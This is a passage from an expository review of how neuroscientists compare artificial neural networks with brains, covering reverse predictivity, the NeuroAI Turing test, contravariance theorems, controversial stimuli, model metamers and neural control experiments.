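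The bigger difficulty is that a method can tell brain areas apart without being able to tell models apart. Suppose a second brain area has a single neuron that responds only to colour, y₃. No weighted sum of A's units predicts it, so linear maps separate this area perfectly from the original target, but they still can't separate A from D. Recovery studies involve the harder task of identifying which network generated the data when every candidate may be a plausible model of the same area. Avitan and Golan found that more flexible maps made this identification less reliable. In Thobani and colleagues' simulation, all the copies had the same architecture and counted as the same thing, so the simulation didn't test whether the method could pick the right model from several different ones.

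The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Flexibility can help when it corresponds to real differences between individuals, as with the nonlinearity, but when it adds no accuracy, as with the seven-layer network, it only makes different things look alike. To test the stronger claim, one would have to generate artificial recordings from one candidate model and check whether the inter-animal maps identify it.

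### Mapping in both directions

Researchers can predict the brain responses of either of two animals from the other's. If a model is to be indistinguishable from an animal by this standard, they should also be able to predict the model's responses from a brain's. The table shows what this reverse prediction adds for the four candidates, without noise or a ridge penalty.

| Candidate | Difference from the target | Soft matching | Target's variance explained by candidate | Candidate's variance explained by target |
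|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | weak size unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | extra colour unit | 0.67 | 1 | 0.18 |
| D | mixed units | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

The target predicts C's animal and size units perfectly, but its R² for the colour unit is 0. The colour unit is three times as strong as each of the others, so it has 9/11 of C's variance, and the target explains the remaining 2/11, or 0.18. D passes in both directions because a linear map can undo a rotation.

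The median R² over C's three units is 1, so summarising by the median would hide the colour unit completely. Thobani and colleagues used the median in their simulations. With a median, extra units may go unnoticed until they make up about half of a network.

In the mouse data, soft matching separated four candidate networks more than the flexible methods did when Thobani and colleagues predicted the brain from the networks, but less when they predicted the networks from the brain. Averaged over both directions, the methods separated the networks about equally.

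Two-way mapping made a larger difference for topographic networks, which arrange their units on a simulated sheet of cortex and are trained to make neighbouring units respond alike. One-way regression had not distinguished them from ordinary networks as models of the human ventral stream. One-to-one matching had favoured them, but every network scored low. When Thobani and colleagues used ridge regression to predict the networks' units from brain scans, the scores differed widely, and networks with an intermediate spatial constraint scored highest. Two-way ridge regression also separated the scores of the four networks in Khosla and Williams's study more than soft matching did.

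A wide separation isn't necessarily correct. If the electrodes had missed the target's size neuron, the recording would explain only half of A's variance, even though A is an exact copy of the target. Noise is also harder to correct for in this direction. Researchers can correct for noise in the responses they predict, but Thobani and colleagues had no correction for noise in the brain scans they predicted from.

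In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) argue that the difference in accuracy between predicting neurons from network units and predicting units from neurons reflects a real mismatch, because predictions between monkeys are equally good in both directions. However, two recordings of similar size should give roughly symmetrical results anyway, so the comparison with monkeys is most convincing if researchers also reduce the network to about as many units as there are recorded neurons. Muzellec and Kar also distinguish "common" units, which the network shares with IT and which matter for behaviour, from "unique" units, which have no counterpart in IT.

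Reverse scores can also depend on a network's dimensionality. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-50s on photographs, without labels or neural data, and controlled how steeply the variance declined from one principal component to the next. If the variance of component i is proportional to i^(−α), a larger α means that fewer components account for most of the variance. In the networks with the largest α, effective dimensionality fell, and the share of the units' variance that 168 recording sites in macaque IT could explain rose from 12% to 29%.

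This could mean that the networks had become more like cortex, where earlier work had found α to be about 1. But the reverse score was highest for networks with α between 1.2 and 1.6, which suggests that they had partly just become easier to predict. They also became worse at predicting the brain, a loss that Kostousov and colleagues call modest. But they report that the harmonic mean of the two directions rose from about 20% to 31%, and those figures imply that the forward score fell from more than half of the variance to about a third. A rule that makes neighbouring units respond alike presumably also lowers dimensionality, which could explain part of the topographic networks' advantage.

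### A pass mark for brain models

In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues turn similarity between brains into a pass mark. Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine by whether people could distinguish its behaviour from a human's. The new test keeps that requirement and adds one about internal activity: a model should differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. For the internal part, researchers

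1. choose a similarity measure and calculate it for every pair of animals;
2. calculate it between the model and each animal;
3. compare the two sets of scores with a statistical test.

The model passes if the test finds no significant difference and the model is not systematically further from the animals than the animals are from each other. Researchers can choose any measure, so passing with linear predictivity doesn't mean the same thing as passing with soft matching. A stricter version would also require copies of the model with different seeds to vary as much as real animals do.

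By this standard, models have little room to improve on some familiar benchmarks. Feather and colleagues show that a feedforward network comes close to monkey-to-monkey similarity on a standard set of macaque IT recordings. They also estimate that models reach about 90% of the similarity between animals in mouse visual cortex. In the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex, the best models are still far below the similarity between animals. They conclude that the field needs new benchmarks more than small improvements on old ones.

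One objection is that the test may be too easy. With few neurons, few stimuli or noisy data, even two brains look dissimilar, so a mediocre model can match a brain as well as another brain does. Feather and colleagues agree that this happens but attribute it to the data, not the test. They recommend checking whether similarity between animals rises as researchers add neurons, stimuli and repetitions. If it is still rising, the standard is too low.

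The statistical part is also weak with few animals, because failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none. Two monkeys, with a map in each direction, give two monkey-to-monkey scores and two model-to-monkey scores. Four scores can be divided into two such pairs in only six ways. Even if the model has the two lowest scores, a permutation test can't give a p-value below 1/6, so no model could fail at the usual threshold of 0.05. The result then depends entirely on the second condition, which has no fixed cutoff.

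Another objection is Goodhart's law, which Schaeffer and colleagues also raised against brain scores. Feather and colleagues reply that their test isn't tied to one measure, and that brain scores have mostly levelled off or fallen as networks improved, which one wouldn't expect if researchers were gaming them. That is a fair answer to the charge of gaming, but a score can be a poor guide to mechanism even if nobody has tried to exploit it.

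They also discuss models that score higher than another brain does. They suggest that such a model may represent something like the average person, much as the average of many people's guesses is often better than any single guess. Noise is a simpler explanation, and it seems important in the largest application of the test to video.

### Networks that outscore other people's brains

Höfling and colleagues compared the 47 networks in their video study with this standard in 19 visual areas. For linear predictivity, the best network equalled or exceeded the average person-to-person score in 13 of the 19 areas. In LO1, an area on the side of the occipital lobe, the ResNet-50 trained on captions reached 1.33 times that score.

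In V1, the best network explained about 17% of the variance in a person's responses, and another person's V1 explained about 15%, which is a low standard. The network is probably not more like a human brain than another human brain is. A person's scan contains measurement noise and a network's activations don't, so the scan is a worse predictor than the similarity between the two brains would suggest. When Höfling and colleagues averaged the scans of the other nine people, which removes much of the noise, the standard was substantially higher. They suggest that this higher standard may be more meaningful.

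With RSA, a V-JEPA 2 network came closest to the person-to-person score, reaching 0.86 of it in V6. This shortfall is harder to dismiss, since the networks again had the advantage of noise-free activations.

### Matching an area's pattern of similarities

Höfling and colleagues add a test that uses all 19 areas together. One person's V1 is very similar to other people's V1, somewhat less similar to their V2, and less similar still to their higher areas. They call this list of similarities the area's alignment pattern. A model of V1 should have a similar pattern, so they correlate the model's scores across the areas with those of real V1.

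For example, suppose V1 in one brain has similarities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 to V1, V2 and a face-selective area in another. A network that scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 on the same areas matches V1 fairly well, but it matches the face area best, so its pattern of scores has a correlation of about −0.7 with V1's. A network that scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.15 has exactly V1's pattern but is a much weaker match. Höfling and colleagues therefore require a network to be close to the best on both the score and the pattern.

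The patterns were consistent between people, with average correlations from 0.68 in V4 and V8 to 0.91 in V1. No network matched people's patterns as closely as people matched each other. V-JEPA 2 networks had the highest scores overall but often had the wrong pattern, so requiring both a good score and the right pattern ruled them out for most areas. This requirement also left far fewer candidates for most areas than requiring a good score alone.

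The test can catch a problem that a one-way score misses. In the earlier example, C predicts the target perfectly, but it would also predict an area that responds only to colour, which the target can't predict. A large network layer may similarly contain features that help predict many areas. Höfling and colleagues argue that such a network can predict a brain area well without being a good model of it.

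To check the patterns, Höfling and colleagues compared them with the density of nerve fibres between areas, averaged over 1,065 people. The patterns matched the fibre densities better than chance in only six of the 19 areas, including V1, V2 and V3. Functional similarity need not follow physical connections, so this doesn't count strongly against the method. More seriously, the study doesn't test how often the correct model would pass. They also chose each network's layer by its score, and another layer might have had a better pattern.

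Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, asks instead whether a brain and a model respond to the same changes between images. The method uses a separate description of the images, such as a language model's representation of their captions, to predict how a given change, say from an object to an animal, should alter brain activity and the model's activations. Linear maps then translate the change in brain activity into a change in the model's activations, and vice versa. The score measures the mismatch, with 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for chance.

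In a simulation, an artificial brain encoded five properties of an object: horizontal position, vertical position, size, orientation and colour. One model encoded only the two positions, and another encoded only the other three properties. Both models scored 0.99 on canonical correlation, the same as a model with all five properties. Other standard measures gave the two models different scores but couldn't show which properties were missing. Kamitani's score was 0.02 for the properties a model encoded and about 0.57 for those it lacked.

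In scans of five people, three vision networks matched the brains most closely on the difference between animate and inanimate things, with a score of 0.39 (lower is closer). The next best property scored 0.52. The test covers only changes that researchers choose in advance and that the separate description can represent, so a model could still differ from the brain in ways they haven't thought to check.

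## Whether a hard enough task leaves only one solution

The methods described so far are attempts to find the right rule for matching a model to a brain. Some theorists think this choice matters less than it seems, because a hard task rules out most wrong models before anyone compares them with a brain. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call this the contravariance principle: the harder a task is, the fewer networks can perform it, and the more alike those networks should be. Many different networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Monkeys and people can recognize objects in cluttered scenes, so a network that can do the same is more likely to work as they do. If so, a loose measure such as linear predictivity may be enough to compare models with brains.

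Cao and Yamins define one task as harder than another if every network that solves the harder task also solves the easier one. The harder task therefore can't have more solutions, which they acknowledge is a tautology. But having fewer solutions doesn't make them more alike. Suppose the easier task allows a connection to have any strength from 1 to 9, and the harder task allows only 1 and 9. The harder task has fewer solutions, but they are further apart on average.

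Cao and Yamins don't claim that any task has a unique solution, and present the principle as a heuristic. They also describe cases in which it would fail. Evolution may have produced one of several workable designs by accident, and there would be no particular reason to expect a network trained on the same task to match it.

### When linear agreement forces units to match

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalize the idea as theorems about two networks made of ordinary layers. Each unit in these layers adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then applies a nonlinearity such as ReLU. The theorems compare the units' values before the nonlinearity.

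Two layers are weakly aligned if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns one layer's sums into the other's exactly, for every input in the task and without losing information. They are strongly aligned if every unit in one layer has its own counterpart in the other, with the same sums up to a scaling factor. In the four-photograph example, A and B are strongly aligned with the target, while D is only weakly aligned with it because D's units are mixtures. C is not weakly aligned with the target, because any linear map from its three units to the target's two neurons loses information.

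A ReLU unit counts as used if its sum is positive for some inputs in the task and negative for others, and the next layer gives its output nonzero weight. A unit whose sum is always positive passes it on unchanged, so it adds nothing nonlinear. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, every used unit in the earlier layer has a counterpart in the other network. They assume that no two units in a layer switch on at the same boundary.

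For example, suppose network P has two units with sums a and b, and network Q has the same sums rotated by 45 degrees, (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. The table shows their outputs after ReLU for three inputs.

| a and b | P's outputs | Q's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1.41 and 0 |

Before ReLU, the rotation turns P's sums into Q's exactly. After ReLU, Q's outputs for the middle input are the average of its outputs for the other two, and any affine map (a weighted sum plus a constant) preserves this relationship. P's first unit outputs 0 for the middle input, but its outputs for the other two average 0.5, so no affine map can produce that unit from Q's outputs. If P's next layer uses that unit, the next layers of P and Q can't be weakly aligned.

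In general, a ReLU unit that later layers use puts a bend in the network's response where the unit's weighted input sum crosses zero. An affine map that loses no information cannot move or remove that bend. So if the next layers of two networks match up to such a map, their bends must coincide, and two units that bend in the same places have the same sums up to scale. Softplus has no sharp bend, but Yamins and Nayebi prove a similar result from its curvature. This would explain why networks have privileged axes, as Khosla and Williams found.

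How many units must match depends on the task. Let d be the number of units in the layer, and let m be the smallest number of used units in that layer with which any network of the same general design can perform the task to a given accuracy. Then

share of units with a counterpart ≥ m/d

If the task forces a network to use at least 80 of its 100 units, at least 80% of its units have counterparts. If 10 units are enough, the theorem guarantees counterparts for only 10%, although the true share may be higher. Yamins and Nayebi use m to measure how hard a task is.

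Real networks are never exactly weakly aligned, so there is also an approximate version:

share of units with a close counterpart ≥ m/d − (error/κ)²/d

The error combines the departures from weak alignment at the two layers. The constant κ depends on the set of networks and on how close a counterpart has to be. In effect, the guarantee allows up to (error/κ)² of the forced units to lack a close counterpart, so with 80 forced units it disappears once the error reaches about nine times κ. Yamins and Nayebi prove that κ is above zero but don't calculate it for any network, so nobody yet knows how small the error has to be.

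### Agreement that spreads upstream

The theorem about successive layers doesn't explain why two networks would be weakly aligned at both layers to begin with. For minimal networks, Yamins and Nayebi prove that agreement at the last layer is enough. Roughly, a layer is minimal if none of its units is idle, duplicated or cancelled out by others.

Suppose the last layers of two networks agree up to an affine map. Each is a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, so once the map is applied, the two sums are equal for every input. If every unit produces a bend in the sum that no other unit in its layer produces, each bend in one network's sum must match a bend in the other's. The units in the layer below therefore match one to one, and the same argument applies to the layer below that. This is the theoretical counterpart of the zippering effect that Thobani and colleagues observed.

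In a deep network, a single unit's bends can form many separate pieces across the space of images. For ReLU, the proof has to assume that all the pieces of one unit match pieces of a single unit in the other network, and that together they determine the unit. The theorem also allows exceptions in which two different layers compute the same function, but these have measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never produce one.

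This argument also applies to a minimal network for an easy task. Difficulty matters mainly because a hard task can make a large network use all its units, and shrinking the network should have the same effect. Cao and Yamins had already advised using networks just large enough for the task, and they mention a small, apparently near-optimal circuit that fruit flies use to navigate.

The approximate version shows how quickly the guarantee can weaken. Let e be the error at the last layer, and suppose it can grow by a factor of up to L at each step upstream. For ReLU units scaled to the same size, k layers up,

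share of units with a close counterpart ≥ 1 − e²·L²ᵏ / [(1 − θ)²·d]

Here θ sets how close a match must be. A θ of 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.98 between two units. With made-up values of 100 units per layer, e = 0.1 and L = 2, the guaranteed share is 0.96 one layer up, 0.84 two layers up and 0.36 three layers up. Four layers up, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

### Similarity tables and transformers

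Matching units don't guarantee a high RSA or CKA score, because duplicating some units changes both scores. Yamins and Nayebi split a network's similarity table into a core that the task requires and a remainder that comes from redundancy. The remainder can be so large that two networks with the same function have very different tables. Once researchers remove the remainder, the theorems about units also apply to the core. Electrodes that oversample some kinds of neuron have much the same effect as duplicating units. In the other direction, a nearly perfect linear CKA score does guarantee approximate weak alignment.

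Each block of a transformer adds its results to a main pathway called the residual stream. Blocks read from the stream and write to it through weight matrices, so changing those matrices can often undo a rotation of the stream. Yamins and Nayebi find that weak alignment spreads along the stream but doesn't force its units to match. Units do have to match in each block's small feedforward network, and a similar result holds for attention. They use this to reinterpret a 2025 study by Kapoor and others, which looked in the residual stream of vision transformers and found little sign of privileged axes.

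### Whether real systems meet the conditions

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable if both are minimal solutions to hard tasks, and that the search for the right similarity measure is "a bit moot". Their conclusion depends on several conditions, and there is little evidence for some of them.

One of the theorem's assumptions is that the two networks compute nearly the same function, and so nearly agree at the last layer. Equal accuracy does not guarantee this. Two networks that each classify 80% of photographs correctly may be wrong about different ones, and even networks that give the same labels can produce them from different activations.

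The agreement must also be very close. Suppose two layers have the same width, all units have a variance of 1, and errors don't grow on the way upstream (L = 1). For θ = 0.9, the affine map must explain more than 99% of the variance for the bound to exceed zero. Even for θ = 0.5, which accepts correlations of 0.5 between units, it must explain more than 75%. The network that Yamins and colleagues built in 2014 explained about half of the explainable variance in IT. At that level, the bound guarantees nothing about single units unless errors shrink on the way upstream.

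Brain recordings don't quite test weak alignment. Electrodes measure firing, which comes after the neuron's nonlinearity, and they sample few of an area's neurons. Many processing steps separate V4 from IT, so the two aren't successive layers in the theorem's sense. The usual regression also runs in only one direction, so it gives C a perfect score even though C isn't weakly aligned with the target.

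Minimality is harder to judge. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that m/d is often moderate or high in trained networks, because the layers of image networks are not very wide for the variety of things they must recognize, and because larger language models keep predicting text better, so the extra units must be doing something useful. But units can be useful without being necessary. If researchers could delete half of a layer's units and retrain the network to the same accuracy, m/d would be at most 0.5 at that accuracy. Yamins and Nayebi agree that estimating m will take experiments of this kind.

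One leading vision transformer could reach a wide range of IT scores while its function stayed the same, which suggests that a large network's function doesn't fully determine its internal representations. A minimal network shouldn't have that much freedom, unless small changes in function explain the range of scores.

Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal brain circuits because they save energy. However, neurons are noisy, and a brain can reduce the noise by averaging over several neurons with similar responses. Exact copies would barely affect the theorems, which count a set of copies as one unit. Near-copies are more of a problem, since the approximate results require units to differ by some minimum amount.

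Training also doesn't pick weights at random, so it could reach the exceptions even if they have measure zero. A method that sets some weights to exactly zero, for example, always ends up in a set of measure zero. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training would favour the exceptions that matter here, but they leave the question open.

If all the conditions held in practice, networks that agreed linearly would also match unit by unit. Thobani and colleagues' copies of AlexNet came close to agreeing linearly but not to matching unit by unit, though noise in their units may be part of the reason. Yamins and Nayebi cite studies in which unit matching between networks was clearly better than chance, but that is far from a share of 0.8.

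### Different circuits with the same behaviour

Biologists have long known of circuits that do the same job with different components. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version of the circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating three-part pattern of bursts in a lobster's stomatogastric nervous system. Their model had three neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths and each neuron five or six possible sets of properties, then ran all 20,250,000 combinations.

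About 20% of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, in which 15 features of the rhythm had to fall within the ranges they had recorded from 99 lobsters. Only 2.2% of the circuits passed. But the circuits that passed still included every combination of neurons, and six of the seven synapses still took every strength tested, from zero to the maximum, while the seventh had to be weak.

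The stricter test therefore removed almost nine-tenths of the solutions without making the wiring of the rest much more alike. This shows a gap in the informal version of the contravariance principle, because fewer solutions aren't necessarily more similar. It doesn't contradict the theorems, which are about activity, not wiring. In this model the firing of the three neurons is the behaviour, so all the successful circuits have similar activity. Since their wiring can still differ, matching the activity of every neuron wouldn't reveal the strengths of the synapses, which are part of the mechanism.

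A defender of contravariance could reply that producing one rhythm is an easy task. Prinz and colleagues note that real circuits must also work in the presence of various neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons and synapses behave, and that this might narrow the range of possible circuits. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of simulated circuits can show that real ones vary so widely.

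Trained networks can also reach several solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained on the same task behaved in many different ways outside their training, but that only a handful of mechanisms produced this variety. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks with the same task and training objective developed several internal structures.

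The most direct test of the contravariance principle comes from Huang and others (2025), whom Yamins and Nayebi cite. They found that on harder tasks, recurrent networks with different starting weights developed more similar activity but less similar weights. This supports the principle for the units' activity, but suggests that harder tasks won't determine how the units are connected.

### The same function with different representations

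Activity can vary too if a network has more hidden units than the task needs. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every possible solution for a linear network with one hidden layer. It multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden activations, then by W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations but leaves the output the same. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as W₂ cancels it.

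In some of these solutions, which Braun and colleagues call task-agnostic, the similarities between hidden activations carry almost no information about the task. In task-specific solutions, the weights or activations are as small as possible, and the training data fully determine the similarities.

Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. The accuracy depended more on the type of solution each network used than on whether the two computed the same function. A task-agnostic layer retains so much of the input that it can predict the hidden layers of networks that compute a different function. But a task-specific layer predicts a task-agnostic one poorly, even when both networks compute the same function. RSA scores involving task-agnostic networks varied unpredictably as the weights changed, even though the function stayed fixed.

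They also altered a ReLU network trained to recognize handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the label it gave to any training image.

These results don't refute the theorems of Yamins and Nayebi. Linear networks have no nonlinearity to single out particular axes, and the last layer can vary even when the labels are fixed. Braun and colleagues did preserve a ReLU network's function exactly, but partly by adding idle or duplicate units, which a minimal network can't have. The results do show that when networks aren't minimal, sharing a function implies little about their internals.

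Noise in the weights might push a network towards a task-specific solution. Braun and colleagues prove that, in linear networks, resistance to this noise is enough to require such a solution, but good performance on new data and resistance to noisy inputs are not. For example, a network that multiplies a number by 6 in two steps could use weights of 6 and 1, or two weights of about 2.45. If each weight varies randomly with a small variance s², the expected squared error for an input of 1 is about 37s² with the first pair and 12s² with the second. Synapses do fluctuate in strength, so brains may face this pressure. Even then, the solutions in a linear network are fixed only up to a rotation, so the noise determines the representational geometry but not the individual units.

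### What networks and brains share

A good deal of evidence suggests that different networks converge on some of the same features. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) describes 50 dimensions in each of 162 vision models and measures how widely each dimension recurs. The models shared a set of interpretable dimensions, which predicted both macaque IT activity and human similarity judgments well. Chen and Bonner likewise found that the dimensions networks share are the ones that best match human brains.

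A set of directions in the whole population's activity recurs from one system to another. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* notes that individual neurons have no standard correspondence between models. Human brains seem to be similar. In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024), the dimensions that people share became fully visible only after hyperalignment, a procedure that fits a map from one person's pattern of brain activity to another's. These findings are good evidence for partial weak alignment but give much less support to strong alignment. However, brain scans are too coarse to show whether single neurons match.

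Systems that share some dimensions can still differ in others. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that brains and networks have representations in common but argues that systematic differences between perceptual systems contradict the strong claim that they all converge on the same structure. Those differences matter more than the overlap for identifying a model, because dimensions that nearly every candidate shares can't distinguish between candidates. If high brain scores come mostly from shared dimensions, that would explain why so many networks have nearly the same score.

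### Which measure should follow behaviour?

Researchers could test at least one of the theory's predictions with existing networks. Linear fits can ignore redundant units but RSA and CKA can't, so Yamins and Nayebi predict that among networks that perform a hard task well, ridge regression scores should follow behaviour more closely than RSA or CKA scores do.

Bo and colleagues found instead that CKA followed behaviour better than linear predictivity did. Yamins and Nayebi reply that many of the networks in that study had random weights and performed badly, so the theory doesn't apply to them. The reply is reasonable, but it only explains why the study may not count against the theory. Nobody has yet shown that linear predictivity follows behaviour better than CKA when the untrained networks are left out.

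Wu and colleagues found that RSA separated families of trained networks better than linear predictivity did. Under the theory, some of that advantage could come from redundancy that doesn't affect what the networks do. Such redundancy may still help identify which architecture produced a recording.

Researchers could test this with fairly little work by repeating Bo and colleagues' comparison using only high-performing networks. But if the theory is right and the networks are close to minimal, their ridge scores with one another should all be nearly perfect, which would leave little variation to compare with behaviour. Researchers would need networks that perform well but make different mistakes, and images that reveal those mistakes.

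## Experiments that separate models with equal scores

Networks that have learned the same task give the same answer to most photographs, so few photographs chosen at random reveal differences in their mistakes. Suppose models F and G predict whether a person will report seeing an animal, and they agree on 95 of 100 photographs. F is the true model, but people sometimes make mistakes, so each response matches F's prediction 90% of the time. Over all 100 photographs, F predicts 90% of the responses and G predicts 86%.

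If the experiment allows only 20 trials, 20 random photographs will include, on average, one on which the models disagree, with a 32% chance of including none. F scores higher 60% of the time, the models tie 36% of the time, and G scores higher the rest of the time. If researchers instead show each of the five disputed photographs four times, F scores higher more than 99.99% of the time.

Selected stimuli are good for choosing between models but poor for measuring how good the better one is. F predicts 90% of the responses to the disputed photographs and G only 10%, which exaggerates the difference between them. The experiment also can't reveal errors that both models make on the other 95 photographs.

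### Controversial stimuli

Researchers can also create images on which models disagree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, started with random noise and gradually changed it until one model detected, say, a 7 and another detected a 3. They scored each image by

c = min{ p_F(7), 1 − p_F(3), p_G(3), 1 − p_G(7) }

where p_F(7) is the probability, according to model F, that the image contains a 7. If F gives 0.95 for a 7 and 0.10 for a 3, while G gives 0.90 for a 3 and 0.20 for a 7, the score is 0.80. The score is high only if both models are confident and contradict each other, so at least one of them must be wrong. Golan and colleagues required a score of at least 0.75.

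The study compared nine models of handwritten digit recognition, trained on the same standard collection. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. When both models in a pair had learned only to assign labels, the images usually looked meaningless to people, which counts against both models. A generative model predicted the ratings best. This kind of model learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best accounts for a new image.

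On the ordinary digits alone, however, the networks that had learned only to assign labels did better than the generative model. Which model did best overall therefore depended on the mix of images, about seven-eighths of which were controversial. In a second experiment, with small photographs, seven models and 60 people, a partly generative network likewise did best overall, but a conventional network did best on the natural photographs. The correct model should do best on both kinds of image. No model in either experiment reached the noise ceiling.

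Guo and colleagues applied the same idea to faces, asking 864 people to rank pairs of faces by how different they looked. On random computer-generated faces seen from the front, no two of the six networks differed significantly. On pairs chosen to make the networks disagree, four of the networks beat the other two. Random photorealistic faces, which vary much more, produced a clear winner. But that winner, a network trained to identify people in real photographs, was one of the weaker models on random computer-generated faces in varied poses. Varied stimuli can therefore partly replace selected ones, but which model wins may depend on the kind of face.

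### Model metamers

Another approach uses model metamers. A model metamer is a stimulus that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at some stage of a model, though it may look or sound quite different. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers by starting with noise and adjusting it until its activations matched those of the natural stimulus. They accepted a metamer only if the two sets of activations were far more similar than those of random pairs of natural stimuli, and the model still assigned the metamer to the original category.

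People then sorted the images into 16 categories. For all ten vision networks in the main experiments, they easily recognized metamers from early stages, but their accuracy on metamers from the last stages was close to chance. Four of these networks had ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th and 11th on a benchmark of neural prediction. Networks trained without labels and networks for recognizing speech had the same problem.

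A photograph and its metamer have nearly the same activations at the matched stage, so any linear probe fitted to that stage must predict nearly the same neural response to both. If people see a dog in one and noise in the other, their brains must respond differently somewhere, and no choice of weights lets the probe reproduce that difference. The experiment measured only recognition, so it doesn't show which brain area responds differently.

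Across 26 vision networks, metamer recognizability did not correlate significantly with Brain-Score results in any of the four areas after correction for multiple tests. The correlation in IT was modest, well below the maximum of 0.92 that the reliability of the two measures would allow. Networks with similar brain scores could therefore differ greatly on this test.

Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable to people, but training that reduced a network's reliance on texture did not. Resistance to adversarial images was not enough to make metamers recognizable. An AlexNet with a first stage modelled on V1 and an AlexNet that filtered out fine detail before reducing resolution were equally resistant, but the second had much more recognizable metamers. Other networks also usually failed to recognize a standard network's late-stage metamers, so a large part of what a network ignores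 seems to be specific to that network.

Passing the test proves little on its own. A model that copied its input would pass, because its only metamers would be copies of the original image. Feather and colleagues therefore recommend the test as a supplement to brain prediction.

### Controversial sounds in a brain scanner

Selecting stimuli for brain recordings is harder because an experiment measures hundreds or thousands of responses at once, and researchers can't design a separate stimulus for each. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, looked for one set of sounds that would distinguish models across the whole human auditory cortex. They compared a standard speech-recognition network with an adversarially trained version. With natural sounds, the two networks predicted brain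 scans about equally well, and their predictions were almost as similar to each other as those of one network fitted twice to different sounds.

Models with such similar predictions tend to get similar scores. Suppose one model's predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with a voxel's responses. If a second model's predictions have a correlation of 0.95 with the first's, and the rest of their variation is unrelated to the voxel's responses, the second model scores 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. Under the same assumption, it would score zero if the two models' predictions were uncorrelated.

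Skrill and colleagues therefore adjusted sounds to bring the covariance between the two models' predictions close to zero in every voxel, while keeping the predicted responses large and varied. They then scanned six new people. On natural sounds, the models were again nearly indistinguishable. On the controversial sounds, the standard network's accuracy fell almost to zero, while the adversarially trained network did slightly better than on natural sounds. The procedure for making the sounds treated the two networks alike, so it doesn't explain this difference.

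Unfamiliar stimuli don't always separate models, because the models' predictions must also differ on them. Harel (2025), in *Brittle Brain Encoding Poor Out of Distribution Generalization*, found that models with similar accuracy on the task levels used for fitting all failed to generalize to new levels. The drop in accuracy was generally larger than the differences between the models. More suitable recordings are becoming available, including high-resolution human scans that Kay, Cichy and colleagues (2026) describe in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*.

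Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) summarizes a 2026 review by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte that connects this work to Bayesian optimal experimental design, in which researchers choose the stimulus they expect to most reduce their uncertainty about the models. In the example with F and G, each response to a photograph on which the models disagree changes the odds by a factor of nine, while a response to one on which they agree leaves the odds unchanged.

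### Control as a test

Researchers should also be able to use a fitted model of a neuron to change an image so that the neuron fires more or less. To test this, they fit the model to the neuron's responses to natural images, alter new images until the model predicts a chosen level of firing, and show the altered images to the animal.

*Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried this with a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. The team recorded from face-selective parts of IT in two macaques and fitted both networks to responses to 800 photographs. At many recording sites, the two networks predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well. For the five most reliable sites, the team made 11 versions of each of ten photographs, with predicted responses ranging from below the original's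 to above it, and showed them to the monkey the next day.

In the first monkey, the average correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.855 for images made with the adversarially trained network and 0.470 for those made with the standard one. In the second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The adversarially trained network mostly changed the contours of faces, while the standard network changed textures such as hair and fur. The team also made controversial images, for which one network predicted strong firing and the other weak. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the responses to these images.

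A larger experiment suggests that this isn't limited to two networks or to face-selective sites. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes recordings from V3, V4 or anterior IT in five macaques, with ten networks fitted to neural responses to about 1,000 photographs. All the networks except AlexNet predicted responses to new photographs about equally well, but their altered images looked very different. Images altered using adversarially trained ResNets and vision transformers controlled neurons most consistently, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites.

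### Why a good predictor can be a poor controller

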